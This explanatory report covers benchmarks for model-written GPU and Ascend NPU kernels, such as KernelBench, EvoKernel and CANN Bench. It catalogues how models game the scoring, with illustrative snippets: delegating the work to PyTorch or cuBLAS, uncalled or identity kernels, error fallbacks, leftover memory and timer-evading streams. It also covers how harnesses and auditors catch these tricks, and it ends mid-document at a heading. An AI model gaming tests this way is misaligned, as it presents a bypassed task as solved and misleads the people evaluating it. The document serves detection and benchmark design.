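# How code-generating models avoid writing the accelerator kernel they were asked for, and how this is detected

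## How an accelerator kernel is written, called and scored

An accelerator kernel is a function that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a neural processing unit (NPU) or a similar chip and does the numerical work of a neural network. Writing a fast one takes time and detailed knowledge of the chip, and since 2025 researchers have increasingly tried to get language models to do it. A benchmark sets the task, a program runs the code that the model submits, and the model gets credit if the code produces the right output quickly. Some submissions get credit without a working kernel because the code around the kernel computes the result, usually by calling the library function that the kernel was meant to replace. This shortcut is called delegation below. Recognising it requires knowing what each layer of a submission does and what the benchmark measures.

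### From Python to the device

The unit of work is the operator, which is one mathematical step in a network, such as a matrix multiplication, a convolution or a ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero). PyTorch, the Python library in which most researchers write their networks, comes with fast kernels for the common operators. A small layer that computes y = relu(xW + b) has three operators, so writing it as three PyTorch calls runs three kernels in turn. The first multiplies x by W and writes the product to the device's main memory, the second reads the product back and adds b, and the third reads the sum and applies the ReLU. Main memory is slow, so these reads and writes take time. A single kernel that does all three steps can keep each number in the chip's small, fast memory until it is final. Engineers call this fusion, and it is a common reason to write a new kernel.

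New architectures and new chips also need new kernels, which can take years to write. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark used in much of this research, gives the example of attention, the central operation of the Transformer architecture. FlashAttention, a fast kernel for attention, appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer. Engineers took two years after the release of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs to adapt the algorithm to them. FlashAttention-2, written for older hardware, lost 47% of its hardware utilisation when moved from the A100 to the H100, a Hopper GPU.

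An honest submission for the running example has three layers. In the pseudocode below, x is an M × K matrix and W is a K × N matrix.

```
# KERNEL: runs on the device, does all the arithmetic
kernel linear_relu(x, W, b, y):
    row, col = position of this thread
    if row < M and col < N:
        acc = b[col]
        for k in 0 .. K-1:
            acc = acc + x[row, k] * W[k, col]
        y[row, col] = max(acc, 0)

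# BINDING (C++ glue code): runs on the CPU
function linear_relu_launch(x, W, b):
    y = empty(M, N)                  # reserves memory only
    launch linear_relu with M x N threads
    return y

# MODULE (Python glue code): what the benchmark calls
class ModelNew:
    init:        store W and b
    forward(x):  return linear_relu_launch(x, W, b)
```

The benchmark passes x to `forward`, which passes x, W and b to the binding, the C++ layer that makes a compiled kernel callable from Python. The binding reserves memory for y and launches the kernel. The device runs the kernel in many parallel threads, one for each entry of y. Each thread multiplies one row of x with one column of W, adds the bias, applies the ReLU and stores the result. The binding and the Python module together make up the glue code, which allocates memory and starts the kernel but should do none of the operator's arithmetic.

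This version is correct but slow because neighbouring threads repeatedly fetch the same rows and columns. A fast version would load W in blocks, called tiles, and share each tile among many threads. The work would still be divided between the layers in the same way.

### One file or six parts

On NVIDIA GPUs, all three layers often share one Python file. In CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, the kernel and the binding are C++ code inside Python strings, which a PyTorch utility compiles when the file runs. Ouyang and colleagues print a model-written submission of this kind for a matrix product. Its kernel has the same loop as the one above, its binding allocates the output and launches blocks of 16 by 16 threads, and its `forward` is a single line. In Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels in Python syntax, the kernel is a Python function launched by a Python wrapper, so the author writes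 no C++ binding. In both cases the file already imports PyTorch, so calling one of its operators takes only one line.

A model writing a kernel for Huawei's Ascend NPUs has to deliver the kernel's components separately. *MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers GPUs, NPUs and Google's TPUs, explains that Ascend C, the NPUs' kernel language, has no utility that automatically compiles a kernel and binds it from Python. *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses six components. It presents EvoKernel, a system in which a language model drafts an Ascend C kernel and then improves it over repeated attempts. The table follows the paper's printed example, a kernel for the tanh function.

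| Part | Contents | Place for mathematics? |
|---|---|---|
| `project_json_src` | The operator's interface | No, it only declares |
| `host_tiling_src` | The parameters that the CPU sends to the kernel: total length, tile length, number of blocks | Yes, for tiling |
| `host_operator_src` | CPU code that sets those parameters, infers the output's shape and type, and registers the operator | Yes, for tiling and shapes |
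| `kernel_src` | NPU code that copies a tile in, computes tanh and copies the result out | Yes, the operator's own arithmetic |
| `python_bind_src` | The binding: allocates the output and launches the kernel | No |
| `model_src` | The class `ModelNew`, whose `forward` calls the binding | No |

Zheng and colleagues describe the last two as files for "glue" and dispatch only, and they reject a submission that computes there. They allow mathematics in the two host parts, but in the tanh example the host code just calculates how to divide the work into at most 32 blocks and into tiles of up to 8,192 numbers. It reads the input's shape and data type, while only the kernel reads the tensor's values.

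The kernel computes tanh by calling `AscendC::Tanh`, a ready-made Huawei function that runs on the NPU from within the kernel, rather than building it from additions and multiplications. The rule therefore restricts where the computation happens but allows considerable use of ready-made functions there. An Ascend version of the running example would look much the same. `kernel_src` would multiply the matrices on the NPU's cube units, which specialise in matrix work, and apply the bias and the ReLU on its vector units. The binding would reserve memory for y and issue one launch command.

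### How a benchmark scores a submission

A harness is the program that compiles, tests and times a submission. KernelBench provides one together with 250 tasks. Each task gives the model a reference implementation, which is a PyTorch class named `Model`, and two functions that generate its inputs, which have fixed shapes. For the running example, the `forward` method of `Model` would be the one line `relu(x @ W + b)`. The model answers with a class named `ModelNew`. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, states the objective as a faster version of the module "that has the same input-output behavior". The standard KernelBench prompt lets the model replace some operators and keep others.

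Level 1 has 100 single-operator tasks. Level 2 has 100 tasks that chain several operators, and the running example is one of them. Level 3 has 50 complete architectures, such as AlexNet. The benchmark's announcement, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, adds a Level 4 of 20 "aspirational" tasks. METR left these out because they require reading large codebases.

**Correctness.** No program can decide in general whether two other programs always give the same output, so the harness runs `Model` and `ModelNew` on five random inputs and compares the results. To check whether five inputs were enough, Ouyang and colleagues ran 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. The 50 kernels that passed all five tests also passed on all 100 inputs, and the 19 that returned wrong values failed every time.

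The comparison cannot demand exact equality, because computers round, and a kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order rounds differently. Wen and colleagues accept an output if, for every entry,

```
|submission - reference| < atol + rtol * |reference|
```

with both tolerances set to 0.01, and Zheng and colleagues use the same values. Where the reference is 3, any answer within 0.04 passes. PyTorch's own defaults for 32-bit numbers, which drisspg (2025) lists in a note on rounding error, would allow a deviation of about 0.000014. Wen and colleagues chose the loose setting to leave room for kernels that gain speed by computing in lower precision. Such choices seldom get a second look: Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, finds that most kernel tests rely on hand-picked thresholds copied from one test to the next.

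A loose tolerance can let a wrong kernel pass when the correct outputs are tiny. If every entry of the reference output is below 0.01, a submission that returns zeros passes. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, reports that METR had removed 43 tasks from Levels 1 to 3, some because their outputs were in this range and others because their output was the same for any input. The mean of a softmax, for example, is constant because the softmax's outputs always sum to one, so their mean depends only on how many there are. The lab fixed most of the affected tasks and replaced a few.

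**Speed.** The harness runs `forward` three times to warm up, then times 100 runs using markers that the GPU records before and after the work. Speedup is the mean time of the reference, `Model`, divided by that of the submission, `ModelNew`. Many of the original tasks finished within microseconds, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel hid the difference between good and poor kernels. The revision enlarged these tasks, taking the ReLU task, for example, from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, an implementation that the UK government hosts, still defaults to five correctness trials and 100 timed runs. For Ascend, Zheng and colleagues take the time from Huawei's profiler, which separates work on the chip from CPU overhead.

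KernelBench combines the two measurements in a metric called fast_p, the share of tasks on which the submission is correct and its speedup exceeds p:

```
fast_p = (1/N) * (number of tasks with correct output and speedup > p)
```

N is the number of tasks, fast_0 is the share of submissions that are correct, and fast_1 is the share that are correct and faster than PyTorch. In the original experiments DeepSeek-R1, one of the best models then tested, reached a fast_1 of 12% on Level 1 and 36% on Level 2 with one attempt per task. A year later Zheng and colleagues reported correct CUDA kernels for all 250 tasks and a fast_1 of 68%, after 30 rounds of attempts. METR instead averages the speedups with a geometric mean, so a fourfold speedup on one task and a fourfold slowdown on another cancel out.

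**Repeated attempts.** Many results allow the model several tries. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts passes the correctness test. At pass@4, Zheng and colleagues measured 92% for GPT-5.2 on Level 1 in CUDA and 14% on the same level in Ascend C, a gap that they put down to the scarcity of public Ascend code. The choice of k matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, then

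```
pass@k = 1 - (1 - q)^k
```

so a success rate of 5% per attempt becomes 79% over 30 attempts. The same arithmetic holds for shortcuts. On a task that a model cannot solve honestly, a bypass that turns up in one attempt out of twenty will probably appear within 30, and if the harness accepts it, the task counts as solved.

### From score to reward

Reinforcement learning turns these measurements into a training signal. The model writes a kernel, the harness runs it, a formula converts the result into one number, the reward, and an update makes high-reward behaviour more likely. EvoKernel has two such formulas. Until it has a working kernel for a task, an attempt earns +1 if it compiles, gives the right output and passes a screen for shortcuts, and −1 otherwise. After that the aim is speed. An attempt that fails still earns −1, and one that works earns

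```
r = tanh(log b - log t)
```

where b is the best time so far and t is the new time. A kernel twice as fast as the previous best earns 0.6, an equally fast one earns 0, and one that takes twice as long earns −0.6. The tanh keeps the reward below 1 however large the speedup. EvoKernel uses these rewards, after rescaling the second, to learn which past examples to show the model, and leaves the model's weights alone. Other projects train the weights themselves: *Dr. Kernel*, a paper on reinforcement learning for Triton kernels, presents a 14-billion-parameter model that learned in an environment with its own check for reward hacking.

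Without such a check, the reward reflects only what the harness measures. KernelBench can collect a profiler's breakdown of a run and pass it to the model as feedback, but the original score uses only the outputs and the elapsed time, which do not show where the computation took place. Suppose `ModelNew` drops its kernel and its `forward` returns `relu(x @ W + b)` through PyTorch's own operators. The output matches the reference, the time is about the same, and the task counts towards fast_0. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has seen models submit such code, which it says can "pass correctness checks but sidestep the challenge entirely".

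## What counts as bypassing the kernel, and the forms it takes

The rule against computing in the glue code comes from the appendix in which Zheng and colleagues explain how EvoKernel screens submissions. A language model audits the submissions using a prompt that gives the criterion under the heading "Where is the Math?" The auditor must judge only which files contain the computation, ignoring syntax errors, edge cases and small numerical differences.

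Where the computation is done is therefore a separate question from whether the result is correct. A real attempt at a matrix-multiplication kernel with an indexing error should pass the audit and then fail the comparison with the reference. A binding that calls PyTorch's matrix multiplication fails the audit, even though its output would match the reference.

### A definition

Zheng and colleagues' wording of the rule depends on Ascend's separate files. CUDA and Triton submissions often lack such files, so a general definition has to refer to the kernel itself.

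Let R be the set of operators that the task requires the submitted kernel to compute. If the task asks for the whole of the running example as a kernel, R contains the matrix product, the addition of the bias and the ReLU. Let K be the part of R that the returned output owes to the submitted kernels, that is, the operators that would go missing if every submitted kernel passed its data through unchanged. A submission delegates on a given run if three conditions hold:

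1. The task requires computation in the kernel, so R is not empty.
2. The output is right because the submission computed every operator in R from the inputs during that run.
3. K is smaller than R, so code outside the submitted kernels did some of the required work.

```
K = R                            honest submission
K = {}                           full delegation
K = some of R, but not all       partial delegation
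```

R lists operators but does not specify the algorithm. A kernel may add numbers in a different order, merge steps or split the work into tiles, and K will still equal R as long as the kernel produces the result.

The contents of R depend on the task's instructions. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write CUDA kernels. Its prompt requires the model to replace the PyTorch operators with "raw CUDA kernels" and bars `torch.nn`, PyTorch's collection of ready-made layers, except for parameters, containers and initialisation. Under that prompt, R covers the whole layer. The standard KernelBench prompt allows a model to keep some operators, so a file can follow its rules but break *Kevin*'s.

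Code outside the submitted kernels may still run on the accelerator. When a submission calls PyTorch's matrix multiplication on tensors in GPU memory, PyTorch launches a GPU kernel from its own libraries. That kernel is probably very fast, but the model did not write it. The call to `AscendC::Tanh` in EvoKernel's example is different because it comes from inside the submitted kernel.

The definition ignores motive, so a run counts as delegation whether the model wrote a good kernel but mistakenly left out the call to it, or never tried to write one. Zheng and colleagues come closer to judging effort, since their auditor's prompt defines a submission as valid if the coder "honestly attempted" an Ascend C kernel. In practice, the auditor can judge only from the code, so it also has to decide by where the mathematics is done.

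This report takes the word "delegation" from *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write Triton kernels. The paper uses "computation delegation" for a subtle kind of cheating that simple syntax checks miss. Other papers use the terms "bypassing", "hacking" or "calling the baseline". The published examples differ mainly in whether the submission contains a kernel, whether that kernel runs, and whether it affects the output. The snippets below adapt these examples to the running example, and `linear_relu_launch` is the honest binding unless a snippet redefines it.

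### Submissions without a kernel

**Copying the reference.** The simplest form repeats the task's own code under the new class name.

```
class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.relu(x @ self.W + self.b)
```

Baronio and colleagues show such a submission for a ReLU task. Its `forward` creates PyTorch's own ReLU layer, applies it to the input and returns the result. The harness marked the submission correct and recorded a speedup of 1.0.

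The copied call can cover much more than a ReLU. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) describe six kinds of cheating they observed at Makora, a company that trained GPT-5 to write Triton kernels. They call this kind the "baseline kernel". In their example, one line passes the input and two state tensors through PyTorch's LSTM, a complete recurrent layer. Zheng and colleagues' example for Ascend calls a convolution layer, `self.conv()`, inside `forward`.

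The length of a call is a poor guide to how much computation it hands over. In the snippet above, the single character `@` computes the whole matrix product, which takes M × N × K multiplications, where K is the inner dimension of the matrices. The bias takes only M × N additions and the ReLU M × N comparisons. If K is 4,096, the `@` accounts for thousands of times more arithmetic than the rest of the line. Woo and colleagues mention `@` and `torch.nn` as ways models pass computation to PyTorch.

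**Computing in the binding.** The same copy can sit one layer lower, in C++.

```
Tensor linear_relu_launch(Tensor x, Tensor W, Tensor b) {
    return at::relu(at::add(at::matmul(x, W), b));
}
```

The prefix `at::` refers to ATen, the C++ library underneath PyTorch's Python operators. The Python module is now identical to the genuine one. Its `forward` still calls `linear_relu_launch`, so someone who reads only the Python code will think that a custom kernel performs the computation.

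Zheng and colleagues forbid bindings from using ATen calls to perform the computation, such as `at::matmul` and `at::add`. They permit `at::empty`, `at::zeros` and `at::empty_like`, which allocate the output, so an ATen call in a binding does not by itself prove that the kernel was bypassed. The auditor's prompt also describes a binding that allocates the output tensor, as a legitimate one would, but then computes the results with standard PyTorch functions and never invokes the kernel.

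Besides PyTorch, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab names cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of matrix routines, which C++ code can call directly. A binding that called cuBLAS would contain no `at::matmul`, but the definition treats it the same way because the matrix product would still come from a kernel the model did not write.

### Kernels that never run

**A kernel that nothing calls.** Here the submission contains a kernel, possibly a good one, next to a copy of the reference.

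```
@triton.jit
def linear_relu(x, W, b, y, M, N, K):
    ...                          # a complete, plausible kernel

class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.relu(x @ self.W + self.b)
```

The marker `@triton.jit` makes Triton compile the function below it for the GPU, but no line in this file launches `linear_relu`. Tehrani and colleagues call this the "forgotten kernel". Their example is a kernel for positional embeddings (the part of a network that encodes word order) that the module never invokes. The example in *Dr. Kernel* is an unused kernel for LayerNorm, an operator that rescales a layer's values.

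*Dr. Kernel* links this form to how earlier projects assigned rewards. AutoTriton, another model for Triton kernels, received zero reward during training for any code without the `@triton.jit` marker. It still produced submissions that included a marked function but never called it. Such a function satisfies a rule about the file's contents and adds no running time.

The Stanford lab has seen models write a CUDA kernel and then call either a higher-level operator or "a simpler naive implementation" instead. The lab describes both as the same pattern, but the definition treats the second case differently. Suppose the file holds an elaborate tiled kernel that nothing calls and a plain one-loop kernel that `forward` launches. If the plain kernel computes the product, the bias and the ReLU, then K equals R and the submission is honest, though slower than a quick look at the source would suggest.

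**Inheriting from the reference.** A submission can take over the reference's `forward` without repeating a line of it.

```
class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return linear_relu_launch(x, self.W, self.b)

class ModelNew(Model):           # Model is the reference
    pass
```

When a Python file defines two classes with the same name, the later one replaces the earlier. The harness therefore gets the second `ModelNew`, which adds nothing to `Model` and so has the reference's weights and `forward`. Baronio and colleagues print an excerpt with this structure, in which the first class holds a CUDA implementation and the second inherits from the reference. The snippet contains no PyTorch operators, because the submission inherits the `@` and the `relu` from the task's own code.

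**Falling back after an error.** Another form tries the kernel and keeps the reference in reserve.

```
def forward(self, x):
    try:
        return linear_relu_launch(x, self.W, self.b)
    except Exception:
        return torch.relu(x @ self.W + self.b)
```

If the first `return` raises an error, Python moves on to the second. In the example from Baronio and colleagues, the submission wraps a faulty CUDA kernel for ReLU this way. When the kernel fails, the code prints a message that the custom kernel did not compile and that the default ReLU will be used instead, then returns PyTorch's result.

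This code is an honest submission on a machine where the kernel compiles and launches, but full delegation on one where the kernel fails, which is why the definition refers to a given run. The fallback does not run if the kernel returns wrong numbers without raising an error. The harness then receives those numbers and the submission fails.

This kind of fallback can be sensible in ordinary software, where a user would prefer a slow answer to a crash. In a benchmark, however, it gives a broken kernel the same score as the reference.

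**A branch that never reaches the kernel.** An ordinary `if` can have the same effect without any error.

```
def forward(self, x):
    if self._ext is None:        # always true
        return torch.relu(x @ self.W + self.b)
    return linear_relu_launch(x, self.W, self.b)
```

Tehrani and colleagues call this a "ghost optimization". In their example, the same test, `self._ext is None`, chooses between a library call for attention and an optimised Triton kernel. The test resembles a routine check that an extension has loaded, but it is always true, so the program always takes the library branch. Unlike an uncalled kernel, this one has a call in `forward`, and a reader has to work out the value of `_ext` to see that the call never runs.

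The example in *Dr. Kernel* uses a flag that PyTorch itself provides. Every PyTorch module has an attribute called `self.training`, which is true by default and becomes false when someone switches the module to evaluation mode. Some layers need it because they behave differently during training. The submission in *Dr. Kernel* defines a Triton kernel, never calls it, and also skips the real computation while the module is in its default training mode. A version for the running example could look like this:

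```
def forward(self, x):
    if self.training:            # true by default
        return torch.empty(x.shape[0], self.W.shape[1])
    return torch.relu(x @ self.W + self.b)
```

In evaluation mode this is plain delegation, because PyTorch computes the right answer. In training mode the function allocates memory and returns almost immediately without doing any arithmetic. This version would get credit for both a correct result and a large speedup only if the harness checked the output in evaluation mode and measured the time in training mode. The paper reports that skipping the computation inflated the measured speedup of its example. Such a submission combines delegation with a false time, which is a separate kind of cheating.

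### Kernels that run but change nothing

**Dummy and identity kernels.** Some submissions do launch a kernel, but only after a library has finished the work.

```
def forward(self, x):
    y = torch.relu(x @ self.W + self.b)
    return triton_copy(y)        # copies y, computes nothing
```

Tehrani and colleagues call this an "identity kernel". In their example, PyTorch's GRU, another recurrent layer, produces the output, and a Triton kernel copies it. Woo and colleagues give a similar example in which `torch.matmul` does the matrix multiplication and the Triton code only moves data. In both submissions, the GPU runs a real Triton kernel that handles the final output, so checking whether the returned tensor came from a submitted kernel is not enough. Under the definition, the test is what would go missing if the kernel passed its data through unchanged. Nothing would go missing for a copy,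 so K is empty.

The kernel can also do arithmetic that cancels out. Tehrani and colleagues found code that adds a tensor of zeros to one value and multiplies another by a tensor of ones, each time with a Triton kernel. They classify it separately, as a "no-op kernel". For the running example it would be:

```
y = torch.relu(x @ self.W + self.b)
y = triton_add(y, torch.zeros_like(y))
y = triton_multiply(y, torch.ones_like(y))
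return y
```

In a less obvious variant of the running example, PyTorch computes the full expression and the submitted kernel then applies a ReLU to the result. This second ReLU changes nothing, because PyTorch's ReLU has already set every negative number to zero. K is therefore empty here too, even though the kernel has a plausible name, plausible mathematics and an operator that the task asked for. If PyTorch computed only `x @ W + b` and left the ReLU to the kernel, K would contain the ReLU and the submission would be partial delegation, which some tasks permit.

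None of these kernels makes the program faster. A copy kernel has to read all of y from device memory and write it back, and a kernel that adds zeros has to read those too, so the submission will usually run a little slower than a plain copy of the reference. The added kernel launch helps only where a check tests for one.

Zheng and colleagues use the term "dummy kernel" for a kernel that is empty or returns constant values while the binding performs the computation. Their auditor's prompt also rules out a kernel that "purely performs a copy".

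**Discarding the kernel's output.** The kernel may even do the right mathematics, as long as nobody uses the result.

```
def forward(self, x):
    unused = linear_relu_launch(x, self.W, self.b)
    return torch.relu(x @ self.W + self.b)
```

In the example from Tehrani and colleagues, PyTorch's LSTM runs first. A Triton kernel then multiplies a tensor by a weight matrix and adds a bias, and the code stores the result in a variable called `fc_output`. The function returns part of the LSTM's state and never uses `fc_output`.

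Such a kernel does not have to be right to score, as long as it does not crash. It could return random numbers and the submission would still pass, because the harness compares only what `forward` returns. The program in the snippet does the layer's work twice, so if the kernel is as fast as PyTorch, the speedup is about 0.5. That is too slow to do well on a speed metric such as fast_1, but the submission still counts as correct.

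### Faked results and false times

Delegation is one of several ways to get a good score without a good kernel. The Stanford lab lists four common patterns, two of which are delegation as defined above. The table compares the four patterns with an honest submission.

| Submission | Does it compute the output from the inputs? | Does the measured time cover its work? | Does the submitted kernel do the work? |
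|---|---|---|---|
| Honest kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Library operator, with no CUDA kernel written | Yes | Yes | No |
| CUDA kernel written, library operator called instead | Yes | Yes | No |
| Empty kernel that returns the reference's leftover memory | No | There is no work to time | No |
| Computation that the timer misses | Yes | No | Yes, if the kernel is genuine |

A delegating submission computes correct results, and its measured speed is real, but it uses a method the task forbids. In a real network, it would still give correct answers in about the time the harness measured, unlike submissions of the last two kinds.

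**Leftover memory.** The lab describes generated code that does nothing and still passes. On the running example it would be a binding such as this one:

```
function linear_relu_launch(x, W, b):
    y = empty(M, N)              # reserves memory, does not clear it
    return y                     # launches nothing
```

Allocating memory does not erase its previous contents. If the harness has just run the reference and released its output, the new tensor y can occupy the same addresses and still contain the reference's values. The outputs then match exactly because the harness is comparing the reference's output with values left over from the reference itself.

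Baronio and colleagues found a bug in KernelBench's harness, which ran the reference immediately before the submission. A kernel that correctly computed only part of the output passed the test, because values left over from the reference filled the rest. They fixed the bug by running the submission before the reference.

This case shows why the definition requires the submission to compute the operators during its own run. As in delegation, the computation happened outside the submitted kernel, but here the harness did it when it ran the reference. In a real network, the reference would not run first, so the same code would return whatever numbers were in memory.

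**Work that the timer misses.** A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and a harness that times only one stream can miss work running on another.

```
def forward(self, x):
    with torch.cuda.stream(self.side):       # a second queue
        y = linear_relu_launch(x, self.W, self.b)
    return y
```

If both of KernelBench's timing markers are in the main stream and nothing makes that stream wait for the second stream, where the kernel runs, the timer can stop before the kernel finishes. The lab has seen this pattern, as well as wrongly placed synchronisation points, which are the instructions that make a program wait for the GPU to finish. The model may have written all of the kernel in the snippet itself, and the output may be correct, but the measured speedup is false.

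**Fixed answers.** Woo and colleagues group hardcoded constants with delegation, as two ways Triton code can pass a syntax check without performing the computation itself. Zheng and colleagues likewise reject a kernel that uses a constant to skip part of the computation. Hardcoding and delegation should have separate names, because a kernel with stored answers for the test inputs would fail on any other input, whereas a call to `torch.matmul` works on all of them.

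Returning a constant is sometimes mathematically correct. A kernel that returns the constant mean of a softmax, for example, gives the right answer for every input, so the fault lies with the task. To address this, Tehrani and colleagues removed KernelBench problems that a model could solve by filling the output with a constant, doing nothing or dropping redundant operations.

The same test applies to a module that saves its output and returns it whenever the same input comes back. The saved values would be right, but timed runs on a repeated input would measure a lookup instead of the operator. Lower precision is harder to classify. A kernel that computes with 16-bit numbers where the reference uses 32-bit ones still does the work itself, and the timing measures that work. Wen and colleagues set a loose tolerance, so their benchmark permits this optimisation. It would game the score only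 if the task had asked for full precision.

**What a better harness can fix.** Better measurement can expose many of these fakes. Changing the order of the runs removes the reference's leftovers, fresh inputs defeat stored answers, and a timer that waits for every stream records the missing work. The Stanford lab also recommends comparing each result with the shortest time that the hardware allows. Its example is the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in BF16, a 16-bit number format, on an H100 GPU:

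```
arithmetic:   2 * 4096^3 = about 137 billion operations
              at 990 trillion per second        = 0.138 ms

memory:       3 matrices * 4096^2 * 2 bytes = about 96 MB
              at 3.35 TB per second             = 0.029 ms
```

The GPU has to do both, so the larger figure is the limit. A submission that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds cannot have done the full computation in that time. The estimate assumes perfect use of the chip and no launch overhead, so real kernels usually take longer. The lab advises looking more closely even at results that only come near the limit.

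A delegated matrix multiplication passes this test along with the others. The library's kernel runs on the same GPU under the same limits, reads the fresh inputs and finishes before a properly placed timer stops. It may be faster than the reference, and the speedup can be real, for instance when one library call combines the product and the bias where the reference made two. More random inputs or a more accurate clock would only confirm that the output is correct and the time is real. A benchmark has to examine which code did the computation to find delegation.

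## When using library code is legitimate

Engineers routinely call tuned libraries. PyTorch relies on cuBLAS for matrix products and on cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operators, for convolutions. A library call in a submission is therefore not wrong in itself. It becomes delegation when it computes an operator in R, the set of operators the task requires the submitted kernel to compute. Benchmarks define R differently, sometimes for the same tasks.

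### What the rules permit

KernelBench lets the model choose which operators to optimise. Ouyang and colleagues wanted the task to resemble an engineer's job, so the model has to work out which operations would gain most as well as how to optimise them. It may use any programming language or library, such as Triton or CUTLASS, a collection of NVIDIA templates for building matrix kernels.

The definition is harder to apply when the model chooses what to replace, because R is no longer fixed in advance. If R means "whatever the model decided to replace", a model that replaces nothing has an empty R and, by definition, cannot delegate. On Level 1, where each task has a single operator, a copy of the reference would then be legitimate. The Stanford lab clearly does not accept such copies, so the benchmark has an unwritten requirement of at least one working kernel.

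Zheng and colleagues took their tasks from KernelBench's Levels 1 and 2 but set R to the whole of each task. The same PyTorch code can therefore define a task in both benchmarks, with different rules for answering it.

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Huawei's own benchmark, has a similar rule. It asks for kernels for 53 operators on Ascend NPUs and has 1,060 test cases. CANN, Huawei's software platform for these chips, already includes fast implementations of many operators. A submission may not call one of these, or an equivalent in PyTorch or another library, to compute the target operator. Inside the kernel, it may use Ascend C's built-in functions and other low-level building blocks. Precompiled binaries, whose contents a reader cannot inspect, go to manual review.

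The scoring formula shows why this benchmark needs the rule. An operator earns 20 points for compiling, 30 for correct results and up to 50 for speed, and a kernel that only matches CANN's own implementation gets half of the speed points:

```
20 + 30 + 0.5 * 50 = 75 points out of 100
```

A submission that just called CANN's implementation would run at that speed. Without the rule, it would earn about 75 points for every operator that CANN already covers. Gao and colleagues therefore back the rule with runtime checks.

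*StitchCUDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more favourable view of libraries. Its system uses three language-model agents to plan, write and check complete GPU programs. During training, a language model also grades each program against a rubric that CUDA experts wrote. The rubric rewards the use of CUTLASS and cuBLASLt, an extension of cuBLAS that can combine a matrix product with the steps after it. It also rewards programs that cover more of the reference's operators.

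### One submission, two verdicts

The differences matter for a submission that writes a kernel for the last step of the running example and leaves the rest to PyTorch.

```
def forward(self, x):
    y = torch.matmul(x, self.W) + self.b
    return triton_relu(y)        # a real kernel, written by the model
```

K contains only the ReLU here, so whether this is partial delegation depends on R.

| Rules | What submitted kernels must compute | Ready-made code allowed | Verdict on the snippet |
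|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Operators of the model's choice | Any library | Valid |
| StitchCUDA | No fixed set, but wider coverage earns more | cuBLASLt and CUTLASS earn credit | Valid but weak |
| EvoKernel | The whole task | Ascend C functions inside the kernel | Cheating |
| CANN Bench | The whole target operator | Low-level building blocks inside the kernel | Cheating |

For the two Ascend benchmarks, the verdict refers to the same division of work on an NPU.

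Li and colleagues give a real example of this from Kevin-32B, which Baronio and colleagues trained. The task, the first in KernelBench's Level 2, is to apply a convolution, then a ReLU, and then add a bias. The model wrote one CUDA kernel for the ReLU and the bias but kept PyTorch's convolution layer, which takes most of the running time. Li and colleagues report a speedup of 1.05 in one place and 1.10 in another.

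They call this behaviour "degenerate" but decline to class it as reward hacking, for two reasons. First, the model did write a CUDA kernel. Second, current models can rarely replace every operator in one attempt, so giving such submissions zero reward would leave very few successes to learn from. They report having this problem in their early experiments.

The second reason concerns what a model can learn from, so a benchmark that only measures ability can use a stricter rule. In Zheng and colleagues' tests under such a rule, repeated sampling from GPT-5.2, with 30 attempts per task, solved 3% of the Level 2 tasks on the Ascend NPU. The same model inside EvoKernel solved 76%. The 3% partly reflects the scarcity of Ascend code as well as the difficulty of the rule, but the 76% shows that a system can follow the rule on most of these tasks.

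### When the library call is the optimisation

A harder case arises when the model uses a library skilfully. With cuBLASLt, the binding for the running example could be:

```
function linear_relu_launch(x, W, b):
    y = empty(M, N)
    cublasLtMatmul(x, W, y, epilogue = RELU_BIAS, bias = b)
    return y
```

An epilogue is extra work that a matrix kernel does on each result before storing it. Here the library multiplies the matrices, adds the bias and applies the ReLU in a single launch. The operations are fused, but the model has written no kernel. K is therefore empty, and the submission would count as full delegation under EvoKernel's rule.

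Li and colleagues chose to showcase their system with a program for task 44 on Level 3, a Transformer block consisting of an attention layer followed by two large linear layers. The program runs both linear layers through cuBLASLt in 16-bit precision, reuses the library's settings between calls and keeps its working memory allocated. Attention and layer normalisation stay in PyTorch. The printed code contains no function marked `__global__`, which is how CUDA source declares a kernel.

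The paper reports a speedup of 2.7 times over ordinary PyTorch in its discussion of this program and 3.75 times in the heading above the code. Either speedup would be useful to someone running the network, though some of it comes from the lower precision.

The system's prompts conflict on library calls. The planning agent's prompt recommends cuBLAS for matrix products. The coding agent's prompt requires a `__global__` kernel, on the grounds that the profiler needs one, and forbids a file that contains only library calls. The showcase program uses cuBLAS as the planning agent's prompt recommends, but violates the coding agent's prompt.

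Better mathematics can also make a kernel unnecessary. In another example from Li and colleagues, the reference turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a diagonal matrix and multiplies it by a second matrix:

```
reference:    torch.diag(A) @ B        about 69 billion multiplications
submission:   B * A.unsqueeze(1)       about 17 million multiplications
```

Multiplying a diagonal matrix by a matrix B only scales each row of B by one number, because a diagonal matrix is zero everywhere off its diagonal. CUDA-L1, a reinforcement-learning project for CUDA code, reported a 64.4x speedup for a submission that does this scaling directly in PyTorch. Li and colleagues list the submission as reward hacking because the model wrote no CUDA.

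The speedup is real, however, and the answer is correct for every input. The rewrite literally meets METR's stated objective for KernelBench, which is a faster module with the same input-output behaviour. It should still fail a test of kernel writing. A score that mixes such rewrites with working kernels does not measure how well a model writes kernels.

### Lazy optimization

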